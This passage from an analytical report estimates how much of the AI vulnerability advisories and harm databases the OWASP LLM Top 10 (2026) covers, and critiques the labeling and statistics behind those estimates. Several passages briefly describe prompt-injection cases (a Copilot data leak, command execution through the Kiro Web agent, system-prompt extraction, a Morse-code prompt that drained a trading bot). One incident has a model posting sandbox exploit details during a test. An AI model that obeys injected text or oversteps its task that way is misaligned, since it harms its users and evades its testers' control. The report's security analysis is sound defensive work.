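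The selection also includes 13 general weaknesses that often occur in AI products. Six of them are among the ten most common CWEs in the 295 advisories. The other four are SQL injection and three flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources. It's odd that MITRE left out all three of these flaws, given that 17 of the 100 sampled advisories came under Unbounded Consumption.

A CWE entry and an OWASP category can share a name without covering the same weaknesses. MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. CWE-250 corresponds to too many permissions, which is only one of OWASP's three causes of Excessive Agency. The other two are unneeded tools and missing human approval. In the sample, CWE-250 isn't among the CWEs that occurred with Excessive Agency at least four times.

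CWE-1427 matches its OWASP entry, Prompt Injection, more closely, but it is narrower. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the dictionary page for this weakness, advises that a different CWE might be needed when a prompt includes text from an outside source that the product shouldn't have trusted. OWASP's entry includes such attacks, so it clearly covers the crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but CWE-1427 may not be the right label for that attack.

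MITRE says that AI attacks are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them, and that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from flaws found in most kinds of software.

### How often publishers use the prompt injection label

Few vulnerability records are labeled CWE-1427. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response center (CIRCL), listed 32 such records in early December 2026, two years after MITRE introduced the label.

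Shifat and colleagues assigned Prompt Injection to 18% of their sample. If the same share applied to all 260 relevant advisories, roughly one year of GitHub advisories alone would include about 47 cases. The comparison is rough because some advisories have no CVE number and some injections may need a different CWE. Still, publishers probably leave the label off most of the vulnerabilities that OWASP would call prompt injection.

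Some of the labels are also wrong. One of the 32 records, from 3 December, describes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business servers. The system could load a user's code with administrator rights because it didn't specify where to find a library. The description doesn't mention a language model. The intended label was probably CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing from another vulnerability tracker, includes a similar case in an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment. An extra "1" typed before "427" would explain both wrong labels.

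Other records use the label well. In November 2026, Amazon published a record of a vulnerability in Kiro Web, its online coding agent. An attacker could plant content that the agent repeated back to the user, which could run commands in the user's development environment. The attack worked only when the agent ran on certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon gave the record two labels, CWE-78 for the OS command injection and CWE-1427 for the prompt injection.

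Another November record describes how logged-in users could get the chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, to reveal its system prompt. The record's only CWE is CWE-1427, but in the LLM Top 10 the flaw would also fall under Hidden Context Exposure. No advisories in the sample fell under that entry's predecessor, System Prompt Leakage, but this record shows that public registers do sometimes include such flaws.

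### Why OWASP's crosswalk can't replace the reading

OWASP says the 2026 LLM Top 10 expands its CWE mappings, and Cyber Security News reports that the crosswalk in Appendix A covers all ten entries. A separate online tool, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), maps 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

The Web Top 10's lists let an analyst calculate record coverage automatically, but Appendix A doesn't, because a single CWE can correspond to several entries in the LLM Top 10. In the sample, CWE-77 (command injection) occurred with Excessive Agency eight times, Supply Chain and Prompt Injection five times each, and Improper Output Handling four times, so an analyst couldn't tell from the CWE which entry applied.

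That ambiguity wouldn't affect overall coverage, since a record counts as covered whichever entry it falls under. The larger problem is that CWE-77 also applies to command injection in a home router, so counting every CWE-77 record as covered would include flaws in products that contain no language model. Counting only the AI-specific CWEs would avoid this, but it would miss most of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues placed under an entry.

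The analyst therefore has to identify the LLM software first. Shifat and colleagues did this by hand for 133 packages and plan to use their labeled advisories to develop automated methods. Publishers could also help by adding an AI-specific CWE next to the ordinary one whenever the model contributes to the flaw, as Amazon did for Kiro Web.

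## Coverage in OWASP's own corpus of 6,639 incidents

Lambros and Wilson's set of records was more than 60 times the size of Shifat and colleagues' sample. That was too many to read easily by hand, so they used language models to match the records to OWASP's categories. They wanted to compare the experts' ranking of risks with the public record, but the same labels also give a coverage figure.

By those labels, the 20 risks that OWASP's working group considered for the 2026 edition cover 61% to 64% of the records. Only ten of the 20 are on the list, and those ten cover between 47% and 64%. The second range is wide mainly because it is unclear which classifier produced which count.

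### What the corpus contains

The corpus began as 7,714 records from four public sources. Three list software flaws: CVE, the GitHub Security Advisories and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), which gathers advisories about open-source packages. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects AI incidents and controversies. Lambros and Wilson obtained usable labels for 6,639 records, 6,297 from the three software-flaw sources and 342 from AIAAIC. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that these were the records with enough detail to sort.

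On this account, about 95% of the records in the corpus are vulnerabilities, although Lambros and Wilson call every record an incident. OWASP (2026) likewise says the research behind the new edition is grounded in "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

Lambros and Wilson found the advisories by searching the registers for AI-related keywords. This brought in anything that mentioned "AI" or "machine learning", whether or not the software contained a language model. Unlike Shifat and colleagues, they don't describe removing unrelated packages afterwards, so a list about LLMs should cover less of their corpus.

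They don't mention removing duplicates either. If the duplicates stayed in, open-source software has too much weight in the results, because a flaw in a commercial product usually appears only in CVE.

### How three models labeled the records

Ten of the 20 candidates are the 2025 edition's entries, all of which stayed on the list. Another four are narrower risks that the working group merged into those ten, so a record under any of the four still counts as covered. For example, Invicti reports that Data and Model Poisoning absorbed fine-tuning subversion, in which further training undermines a model's safeguards.

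The remaining six are new candidates that the group is tracking but left off the list. They include Weaponized LLM Abuse, where someone uses AI to attack or deceive people, and Persistent Memory Poisoning, where an attacker corrupts what an assistant remembers between sessions. Records under these six count as uncovered in the calculation below, which is slightly too strict for memory poisoning because the 2026 definition of Prompt Injection includes instructions stored in long-term memory.

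Three language models labeled the records: Alibaba's Qwen 235B, Meta's Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3. Each read a record's text and chose one of the 20 candidates, or "out of scope" if none fit. Lambros and Wilson noted whether all three agreed, two agreed or each chose differently, and treated agreement as a sign of confidence.

Each model could give a record only one label, whereas Shifat and colleagues' annotators could give several. A propaganda video made with AI might fit both Misinformation, which is on the list, and Weaponized LLM Abuse, which isn't. Whether that record counts as covered depends on which label the models assign.

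### Subtracting the out-of-scope records

The models' consensus placed 2,394 records out of scope. The share that falls under one of the 20 candidates is therefore

$$\frac{6{,}639 - 2{,}394}{6{,}639} = \frac{4{,}245}{6{,}639} \approx 64\%$$

Measuring the coverage of the LLM Top 10 itself also requires subtracting the records under the six new candidates. Lambros and Wilson give a count for only one, Weaponized LLM Abuse, which has 863 records. Subtracting those leaves 3,382, or 51% of the corpus. The other five candidates would probably lower this only a little, because two have almost no records and at least two more are near the bottom of the incident ranking.

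This subtraction is valid only if both counts come from the same labels, which is unclear. Lambros and Wilson first describe their classifier as a combined vote of the three models, with "out of scope" as an option. Later they write that the classifier behind the 2026 incident ranking never assigned "out of scope" and placed every record under a candidate. These must be two different classifiers, especially since Lambros and Wilson also compare their scores.

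The 2,394 evidently comes from the three models, because the other classifier never used "out of scope". The 863 could come from either source. If it comes from the other classifier, some of those incidents may also be among the 2,394, and the subtraction removes them twice. If all 863 are, coverage by the ten entries would be close to 64%.

The denominator is also unclear. The public repository holds a single label for each of the 6,639 records, but Lambros and Wilson mention three-model votes only for the 6,142 with published text. If the models voted only on those, the out-of-scope share is 39% instead of 36%. Counting the labels in the two files should settle both questions.

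| What counts as covered | Records in the denominator | Covered | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 20 candidates | 6,639 | 4,245 | 64% |
| All 20 candidates, if only 6,142 records have votes | 6,142 | 3,748 | 61% |
| All except Weaponized LLM Abuse, if the counts don't overlap | 6,639 | 3,382 | 51% |
| The same, if only 6,142 records have votes | 6,142 | 2,885 | 47% |

These figures exclude the 1,075 records without a usable label. With those included, the 20 candidates would cover 55% of all records collected if none of the unlabeled records fit a candidate and 69% if all of them did.

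The size of the AIAAIC portion also allows an estimate of coverage for software flaws alone. Even if all 342 AIAAIC records were out of scope, at least 2,052 of the 2,394 out-of-scope records must have come from the three registers. The 20 candidates therefore cover between 62% and 67% of the register records, assuming the models voted on all 6,639 records. Shifat and colleagues put coverage by the ten entries at 81% to 84%. The looser keyword search probably explains much of the difference, and their annotators' generous use of Supply Chain may explain some of the rest.

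Lambros and Wilson write that none of the out-of-scope records describes a vulnerability inside a large language model. But the models labeled records by whether they fit any of the 20 candidates, not by where the vulnerability was. An ordinary bug in the web page around a chatbot might fit none of them, like the 16 to 19 advisories that Shifat and colleagues couldn't place. The out-of-scope label therefore combines software that has no language model with LLM applications whose failures OWASP has no category for. A team securing a chatbot can ignore the first group but would want to know about the second.

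### The 1,200 records labeled by hand

The project's author labeled 1,200 of the records by hand as an answer key. About 38% of them fit none of the 20 candidates, so the candidates covered about 62%. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

The sample may not be random, though. Lambros and Wilson say it includes records from all three levels of model agreement, but they don't give the proportions. If they deliberately included many records on which the models disagreed, the sample is harder to classify than the corpus, and its out-of-scope share could be too high or too low.

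The reviewer first labeled each record from its text alone, to keep the models from influencing the answer key, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The blind labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final labels differed on 553 of the 1,200 records (46%).

If the first rate applies to the whole sample, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models on about 900 records, then dropped at least 347 of those disagreements after seeing the votes. Some of these changes must have been corrections, since three models can easily catch something a tired reader missed, but others may have been deference. Lambros and Wilson treat the final labels as correct, so the blind step protects less than it seems to.

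With only one reviewer, we also can't measure how often a second person would agree. Shifat and colleagues' two annotators sometimes disagreed even though they had only ten entries to choose from, compared with 20 candidates here. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation and add that the same person has so far reviewed both the labeling rules and the statistics.

The blind label, the consensus and the final label are published separately for each record, so anyone could calculate the out-of-scope share from the blind labels alone. That share would be a better check on the models' 36% than the share based on the final labels.

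### Correcting a count for wrong labels

Lambros and Wilson estimate how often the classifier is wrong and adjust each of its counts to correct for the errors.

The adjustment needs two error rates. Precision is the share of a classifier's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Suppose it puts *N* records under an entry, with precision *P* and recall *R*. About *N* × *P* of those labels are right. These correct labels are a fraction *R* of all the records that belong there, so

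$$\text{true count} \approx \frac{N \times P}{R}$$

Precision for Hidden Context Exposure is 31%. Imagine that the classifier puts 200 records there and finds half of those that belong. About 62 of the labels are right, and 62 is half of the true cases, so the true count is about 124. (The 200 and the recall of one half are invented for the example.)

The classifier's precision varies widely between entries. It is 93% for both Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, but 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which the classifier tends to confuse with Data and Model Poisoning. It also has trouble telling Hidden Context Exposure from Prompt Injection, because attackers often extract the hidden text to write a better injection.

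Some of the estimates rest on very little evidence. Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand, an average of 16 per candidate, and combined these checks with the answer key. Compositional Fine-tuning Alignment Subversion, one of the four folded candidates, had only one check, which found the label wrong. In the model, every precision from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely, for an average of 50%, and the one wrong label lowers that average to 33%. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%, so the estimate is nearly useless, as Lambros and Wilson more or less say.

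They also write that entries with low precision get "large upward corrections" because so much of their count is noise. This is backwards, because if most of the records under an entry don't belong there, the true count should be lower than the observed one. The table shows the formula's result for 100 labeled records, using three of the measured precisions and invented recall values.

| Precision | True count if recall is 80% | If recall is 50% | If recall is 10% |
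|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 93% (Prompt Injection, Supply Chain) | 116 | 186 | 930 |
| 31% (Hidden Context Exposure) | 39 | 62 | 310 |
| 13% (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses) | 16 | 26 | 130 |

Lower precision always lowers the corrected count, while lower recall raises it. The corrected figure exceeds 100 only when recall is below precision, so an entry with 13% precision would need recall under 13% for its count to go up. That could happen, but the noise would not be the cause.

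Elsewhere, Lambros and Wilson correctly note that an entry with 30% precision appears to have more incidents than it does, so the mistake may be in the explanation and not in the code. Their full model is also more careful than the formula because it treats precision and recall as uncertain. It draws 16,000 samples of the plausible values and reports the spread of results, which is why some entries could hold almost any rank from 6 to 20.

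Much of this error affects coverage less than ranking. If the classifier labels a data poisoning case as Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, both entries are miscounted, but the record is still covered because both are on the list. The same is true of confusion between Hidden Context Exposure and Prompt Injection. Coverage changes only when a record moves between the list and one of the six new candidates, or between any candidate and "out of scope".

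### What an assumed recall of 1% does to the harm records

All 323 hand checks were on records from the software registers. For the AIAAIC records, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of precision, and none of recall for 16 of the 20 candidates. They used assumptions in place of the missing measurements.

Where information about precision was missing, they used the flat starting assumption, which has an average of 50%. For missing information about recall, they used a Beta(1, 101) distribution, which has an average of about 1%. That is equivalent to starting from the flat assumption, testing the classifier on 100 known cases and seeing it miss every one.

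Take a candidate with ten AIAAIC records. At 50% precision and an average recall of 1/102, the formula gives

$$\frac{10 \times 0.5}{1/102} = 510$$

Each observed record counts as 51 in the estimate. Seven records would give an estimate of 357, more than the 342 AIAAIC records that received labels. If the recall assumption had also been flat, with an average of 50%, the estimate for ten records would be ten.

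The result is also extremely uncertain. The middle 90% of that distribution runs from a recall of about 0.05% to 2.9%. With precision held at 50%, ten records could represent from about 170 to nearly 10,000. The full model also requires an assumption about the true rates, which may narrow this range, but Lambros and Wilson confirm that the model corrects upward for the low recall.

The 1% assumption, which they call conservative, is conservative about the classifier's ability, but it gives a small and poorly measured part of the corpus much more weight than its size. This matters for Misinformation's second place in the incident ranking, which rests largely on the AIAAIC records. The assumption doesn't affect the 64% coverage figure, which comes from uncorrected votes, but it would badly distort any coverage figure calculated from the corrected rates.

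### Testing the ranking with other models

Lambros and Wilson also asked whether a better classifier would change the incident ranking. Before running any model, they decided that a candidate had to beat the existing 2026 classifier on balanced accuracy and pass a significance test. None of the four models they tried met both requirements.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Existing 2026 classifier | 0.863 |
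| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 0.691 |

Balanced accuracy gives a rare category as much weight as a common one, so a classifier can't score well by always guessing the most common label. Lambros and Wilson say that chance is about 0.5. Random guessing among 20 candidates would score only about 0.05, so they probably scored each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question.

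The test is weaker than it sounds. Lambros and Wilson call the four models "frontier", but the models came out between July 2024 and April 2025. They were well behind the frontier when OWASP published the list in August 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do. Three of the four also voted on the corpus, and the reviewer saw those votes before settling the answer key.

The existing classifier may also have had an advantage unrelated to skill. It always picks a candidate, so it never wrongly labels an in-scope record as out of scope, as the other models can. It gets every out-of-scope record wrong, but a balanced score counts those records as at most one category among 21, even though they make up 38% of the answer key.

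Lambros and Wilson also checked the order of the categories. The Spearman correlation between the existing classifier's ranking and the answer key's was 0.918, where 1 would mean an identical order. The three-model ensemble's correlation was 0.009 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.032 to 0.050, so the two are effectively tied. This is decent evidence that the choice among these classifiers doesn't change the ranking much.

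A correct ranking isn't evidence about coverage, because the counts behind it can still be wrong. If a classifier took the 38% of records that fit none of the candidates and spread them over the candidates in proportion to their size, every count would be about 61% too high, but the ranking would still be correct.

Measuring coverage depends on recall for the out-of-scope records, which was 0% for the existing classifier and 49% for one of the newer models. The existing classifier never labeled a record out of scope, so by its labels the 20 candidates cover 100% of the corpus. The correction formula can't fix this because it would divide a count of zero by a recall of zero, which is undefined.

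A recall of 49% is a problem too. If the three models' consensus also finds only about half of the records that are truly out of scope, and *P* is the precision of its out-of-scope label, then

$$\text{true out-of-scope count} \approx \frac{2{,}394 \times P}{0.49} \approx 4{,}886 \times P$$

If every out-of-scope label were right, 4,886 records would be out of scope, and the 20 candidates would cover 26% of the corpus. For coverage to match the 38% in the answer key, *P* would have to be about 52%. Nearly half of the records that the models called out of scope would then belong under some candidate, and the models would have missed a similar number of records that are out of scope.

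The models' 36% and the reviewer's 38% are close, but perhaps only because two large errors cancel out. The consensus may well have better recall than the single model did. Still, I trust the reviewer's figure more than the models', even though there was only one reviewer.

### Tracing the records to their sources

Doubtful labels are hard to check against the original records. Each record in the published data has an internal identifier such as INC-04490 but no CVE number or AIAAIC reference, and 497 of the 6,639 records have no published text.

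The originals are worth having because the labels don't seem to fit the sources. Lambros and Wilson describe the out-of-scope records as incidents such as facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools, and they attribute the size of Weaponized LLM Abuse to deepfakes and disinformation. Reports of both kinds should come from AIAAIC. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labeled records, so at least 521 of the 863 under Weaponized LLM Abuse must come from the registers of software flaws, which are unlikely to list many deepfakes. Either the models mislabeled many advisories, or the part of the corpus meant for advisories also contains other kinds of records.

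A possible explanation is *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset that had 7,725 records in June 2026, 11 more than Lambros and Wilson's 7,714. Its identifiers have the same form, "INC-" and five digits. The account that publishes it appears to belong to Emmanuel Guilherme Junior. His CyberRisk Alliance speaker profile, *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior*, lists him as the lead of another initiative in the same OWASP project.

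*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* draws on the same four sources and many others, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and companies' threat reports. It also has an entry for every test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for probing language models for weaknesses. If Lambros and Wilson started from this dataset, news stories could have ended up among the advisories, along with some records that aren't about events or products.

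Neither source mentions a connection. The dataset excludes harms that involve only bias or unfairness, so it shouldn't contain many discriminatory hiring tools, which is evidence against a connection. Comparing a few dozen of the published texts would probably settle the question.

If the identifiers do match, an analyst could use the dataset's CVE numbers and links to the original reports to remove duplicates, separate advisories from news stories and recalculate coverage for each. The dataset also has its own labels from the 2025 LLM Top 10, but these can't simply replace the models' votes, because contributors are supposed to leave the OWASP field empty when they're unsure. An empty field therefore doesn't necessarily mean that no entry fits.

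## Coverage of the general AI harm databases

About 95% of the records in OWASP's corpus are vulnerabilities. The general harm databases record what happened to people, and most of their entries don't identify a product flaw. The LLM Top 10 therefore probably covers a much smaller share of these databases. Based on the best available labels, it covers an estimated 21% to 44% of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Even 21% may be too high, because the labels don't show whether a language model was involved.

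### What each database counts

The largest of these databases has more than ten times as many entries as the AIID, partly because it counts different things.

| Database | Latest size | What one entry is | What gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | An event, backed by one or more published reports | Alleged harms and near-harms that pass an editor's review |
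| AIAAIC | At least 1,200 or so events that the AIID lacks | An incident or a controversy | Cases that editors pick from public sources |
| OECD monitor | About 19,051 in mid-November 2026 | A group of news articles about one event | Harms and plausible future harms, as judged by software |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 | An AIID incident with extra labels | Whatever the AIID has admitted |

The AIID figure is from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular summary by one of the database's editors. The database has roughly doubled in two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for March 2026. Both papers' figures give about four reports per incident, so an analyst's total depends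 heavily on whether they count incidents or reports.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is growing faster. It had 14,652 entries in early May 2026 and gained 30% in the next six months. Its newest entries in mid-November included United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a Federal Reserve survey that named AI as the top risk to financial stability, and the dependence of Chinese AI projects on Nvidia chips. All three are hazards, meaning no harm had occurred. The monitor's software also classed a 12-hour outage of Microsoft's Copilot, Outlook and Teams as an AI incident, although Microsoft denied that AI was the cause. Coverage calculations should exclude the hazards, because a list of security risks can't be expected to cover events such as diplomatic talks.

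*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to compare AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It kept an OECD entry only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. It also merged duplicates across the databases and counted an event and any later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated with 2026 figures) reports that the monitor already had more than 16,600 entries in July. Only about a third of the monitor's entries therefore added incidents that were missing from the other two databases.

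The same total gives a rough minimum size for AIAAIC. If the AIID had somewhat over 1,600 incidents at the time, AIAAIC must have contributed about 1,200 that the AIID didn't have. AIAAIC's full size is larger, because this count leaves out every event that appears in both.

### How many entries involve generative AI

Around half of the incidents reported to the AIID now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the MIT tracker. TechRound (2026) reports a separate count by the news site Cybernews, which put 179 of the database's 346 incidents for 2025 (52%) in a deepfake category.

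The share is higher if text generation is included. Atherton sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. Three mostly concern other kinds of AI: physical machines such as robotaxis (18 incidents), decisions by public bodies and other institutions (8), and pricing or employment (5). The remaining 117 incidents, or 79%, nearly all involve generative AI, although a few titles are too vague to tell.

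But the LLM Top 10 covers applications built on language models, which excludes cloned voices on the telephone. A text model is usually the system at issue in three themes: errors in legal and other formal records (19), harmful chatbot conversations (11), and AI agents and cybersecurity (11). These total 41 of the 148, or 28%. This is probably a better starting point for assessing coverage than the 79%, though some of the 41 don't fit an entry either. In several of the chatbot cases, for example, someone allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack.

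The OECD monitor labels each entry with the task the AI system performed. Of the 16 newest entries in mid-November, six were labeled as content generation or chatbots. Sixteen entries from two days are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest a broader mix of technologies than in the AIID.

### Existing labels for these incidents

No published study seems to label the AIID's or the OECD's incidents with the LLM Top 10 and report the share covered. The closest is Lambros and Wilson's work on OWASP's corpus, which includes 342 records from AIAAIC, but they don't check the labels' precision on those records. The public dataset that may be related to that corpus also has a field for OWASP labels, but an empty field doesn't reliably mean that no category applies.

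Other researchers have labeled incidents with the taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *Whose Risks Count?* uses the subdomains to label all 9,001 of its incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to 1,130 AIID incidents to see whether the security issues in AI vendors' disclosure policies match what goes wrong in practice. That question is similar to this report's, but it concerns vendors' policies instead of OWASP's list.

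Only some of the MIT domains have a plausible counterpart in the LLM Top 10, so the MIT labels can narrow down which OWASP entries an incident might belong to, but they can't identify the entry.

### Calculating an upper and a lower bound

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), a statistical paper about the severity of harm, gives the latest complete set of domain counts. It uses the MIT tracker's data from 10 June 2026, when the tracker had 1,498 incidents. The table matches each domain to entries of the LLM Top 10, using the definitions that the AI Incident Database publishes for the MIT taxonomy.

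| MIT domain | Incidents | Nearest LLM Top 10 entries | Match |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | None, because the list leaves out using AI as a weapon | No |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | Misinformation, Excessive Agency, Improper Output Handling | Possible |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | None for most cases | No |
| Misinformation | 196 | Misinformation | Clear |
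| Privacy and security | 112 | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Prompt Injection, Supply Chain and others | Clear |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | Misinformation, when users rely on a wrong answer | Possible |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | None | No |
| Total | 1,498 | | |

The lower bound counts only the domains with a clear match:

$$\frac{196 + 112}{1{,}498} = \frac{308}{1{,}498} \approx 21\%$$

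The upper bound adds the domains with a possible match:

$$\frac{308 + 314 + 42}{1{,}498} = \frac{664}{1{,}498} \approx 44\%$$

An older set of labels gives similar results. The AIID's website shows MIT labels for 988 incidents, with 109 under misinformation, 76 under privacy and security, and 261 under system failures. The lower bound is 185 out of 988, or 19%. The site doesn't give separate totals for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms, but together they account for the remaining 40 incidents, so the upper bound is between 45% and 49%.

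The June data has 510 more incidents than the older set, and 284 more under malicious actors. If the labels on the first 988 incidents didn't change, people misused AI in 56% of the additions. By the same crosswalk, the OWASP list covers at least 24% and at most 40% of the additions. This range is narrower than the one for the whole database because few of the additions were system failures, the hardest domain to match.

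### What the crosswalk assumes

The calculation treats every incident in a domain alike. This is a poor assumption for system failures, because nearly all of them are in one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness" (253 of the 261 in the older set). That subdomain could include both a chatbot that invents a court case, which OWASP has an entry for, and a robotaxi that drives into floodwater, which has nothing to do with language models. Whether coverage is closer to 21% or 44% depends almost entirely on how many of these 314 system failures are like the chatbot's error.

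*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which builds a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit comments, matches this subdomain to three groups of complaints: hallucinations, errors in calling tools, and technical glitches or outages. Hallucinations fit Misinformation, and some tool errors might fit Excessive Agency or Improper Output Handling. An outage would fit Unbounded Consumption only if someone had used up the system's resources.

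Even some of the clear matches are only partial. *Move Fast and Mend Things* pairs the subdomain for security vulnerabilities with prompt injection and flaws in third-party integrations, which OWASP covers, but also with malware that people write with AI's help, which it doesn't. The privacy subdomain includes surveillance by cameras and other systems without a language model, which OWASP doesn't cover either. Counting only the misinformation domain gives a lower bound of 196 out of 1,498, or 13%.

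The crosswalk can also miss incidents that fit the OWASP list. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. That looks like Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency, but a labeler who can choose only one domain might well put it under malicious actors. Counting that whole domain as a possible match would raise the upper bound to 1,231 of 1,498, or 82%.

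It makes sense to leave out the malicious actors domain because OWASP left Weaponized LLM Abuse off the 2026 list, and most of the domain consists of fraud and scams. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes an earlier version of the data in which fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 of the domain's 426 incidents. The 44% figure is therefore a reasonable upper limit in practice, but not a mathematical one.

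The domain labels may be wrong, because a language model assigns them and the published check on its work is small. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently labeled ten incidents, agreed on a final answer for each, and compared these answers with those of eight models. Most models matched the agreed domain about as often as the reviewers had matched each other, but with ten incidents, one changed label moves the score by ten percentage points. When asked again, the models repeated their own answers between 69% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 94% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time. The tracker was still using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and its team plans to relabel the whole database.

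A direct study looks feasible and would avoid most of these assumptions. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident from its record and the articles cited there, with a supporting quotation for each label. On a test of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). Bieringer and colleagues found automated tagging with ChatGPT less useful, but they asked for technical details of security incidents, which news reports often omit. Since the instructions behind *Whose Risks Count?* are public, somebody could rerun the labeling with the ten OWASP entries and "none" in place of the 24 MIT subdomains.

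### Ten consecutive incidents from the AIID

The table below illustrates such labeling with the last ten incidents in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026. The labels are based on the incident titles and the 2026 definitions, so the full reports could change some of them. These ten incidents can't be used to estimate coverage.

| AIID number | What reportedly happened | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
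| 1609 | ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism | Misinformation | The advice was wrong and credible enough to act on |
| 1610 | A man in Queensland distributed AI-generated sexual posters of women | None | A person used AI to harm others, and no LLM application failed |
| 1611 | A woman in Louisiana made AI-generated nude media for extortion | None | Same as 1610 |
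| 1612 | A teacher in Queensland made explicit AI images of students and staff | None | Same as 1610 |
| 1613 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites during a test | Excessive Agency | The model could publish to the open web, which the test presumably didn't require |
| 1614 | Two men in Galicia, Spain, distributed AI-generated sexual images of 22 women | None | Same as 1610 |
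| 1615 | Scammers in Missouri used an AI-generated voice to demand a ransom | None | Voice cloning served as a tool for fraud |
| 1616 | The US State Department presented an AI-generated map with every labeled African country misnamed | Misinformation, doubtful | The output was wrong and people used it, but it may have come from an image generator |
| 1617 | AI dashcams collected truckers' biometric data without consent | None | The product collected the data by design, and no language model is mentioned |
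| 1618 | A landlord used RealPage's algorithms to set rents in San Diego | None | A pricing algorithm isn't an LLM application |

Two of the ten incidents fit an OWASP entry, one is doubtful, and seven fit none. In five of those seven, somebody used AI-generated images or voices against another person. Incident 1613 could also go under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the model made details of a security hole public, but it counts as covered either way.

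The table also shows how the domain method can overcount coverage. The dashcam case would probably fall under privacy and security, one of the two domains with a clear match, so the lower bound would count it as covered even though no OWASP entry fits it.

The share of incidents that fit an OWASP entry can vary widely from one set of ten to another. Incidents 1513 to 1522 are all about AI-generated videos in Kosovo, mostly political ones, and none fits an entry. Among incidents 1571 to 1580, five fit, all of them court cases in which lawyers or a tribunal relied on citations or quotations that AI had made up.

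Misinformation is the most common match in these examples. Shifat and colleagues found no case of it in their 100 security advisories, so someone who looked only at advisories might not see why OWASP lists it.

### How news coverage shapes the records

These shares all depend on what reporters write about and what editors have time to collect. Companies rarely report their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the US financial regulator both before and after the event, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Most of the details therefore come from victims, police, courts and journalists, who usually know more about the harm than about how the software failed.

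A single event can produce many articles, so counting articles instead of incidents would give a famous case dozens of times the weight of an obscure one. The databases also overlap, so adding the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD totals would count the best-known events up to three times.

Editors' choices also affect the coverage figure. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the May to July batch are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. None of the 15 incidents seems to fit an OWASP entry, so this one search lowers the share of incidents that the OWASP list covers.

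Without searches of this kind, the AIID leans towards English-speaking countries. Nine of the ten incidents in the table above took place in the United States or Australia or involved an American company. The editors are trying to correct this, and a spring roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes fake medical advertisements and other manipulated videos from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. The OECD monitor seems less affected. Only four of its 16 newest entries in mid-November were from the United States or Ireland, and the rest came from places such as Greece, South Korea, Poland and Taiwan. Local reporting often concerns scams, so wider language coverage may lower the share of incidents that the LLM Top 10 covers.

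The AIID also adds old incidents. Of the ten in the table, one dates from 2020 and another from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A batch of new entries therefore mixes new failures with older ones that an editor has only just found.

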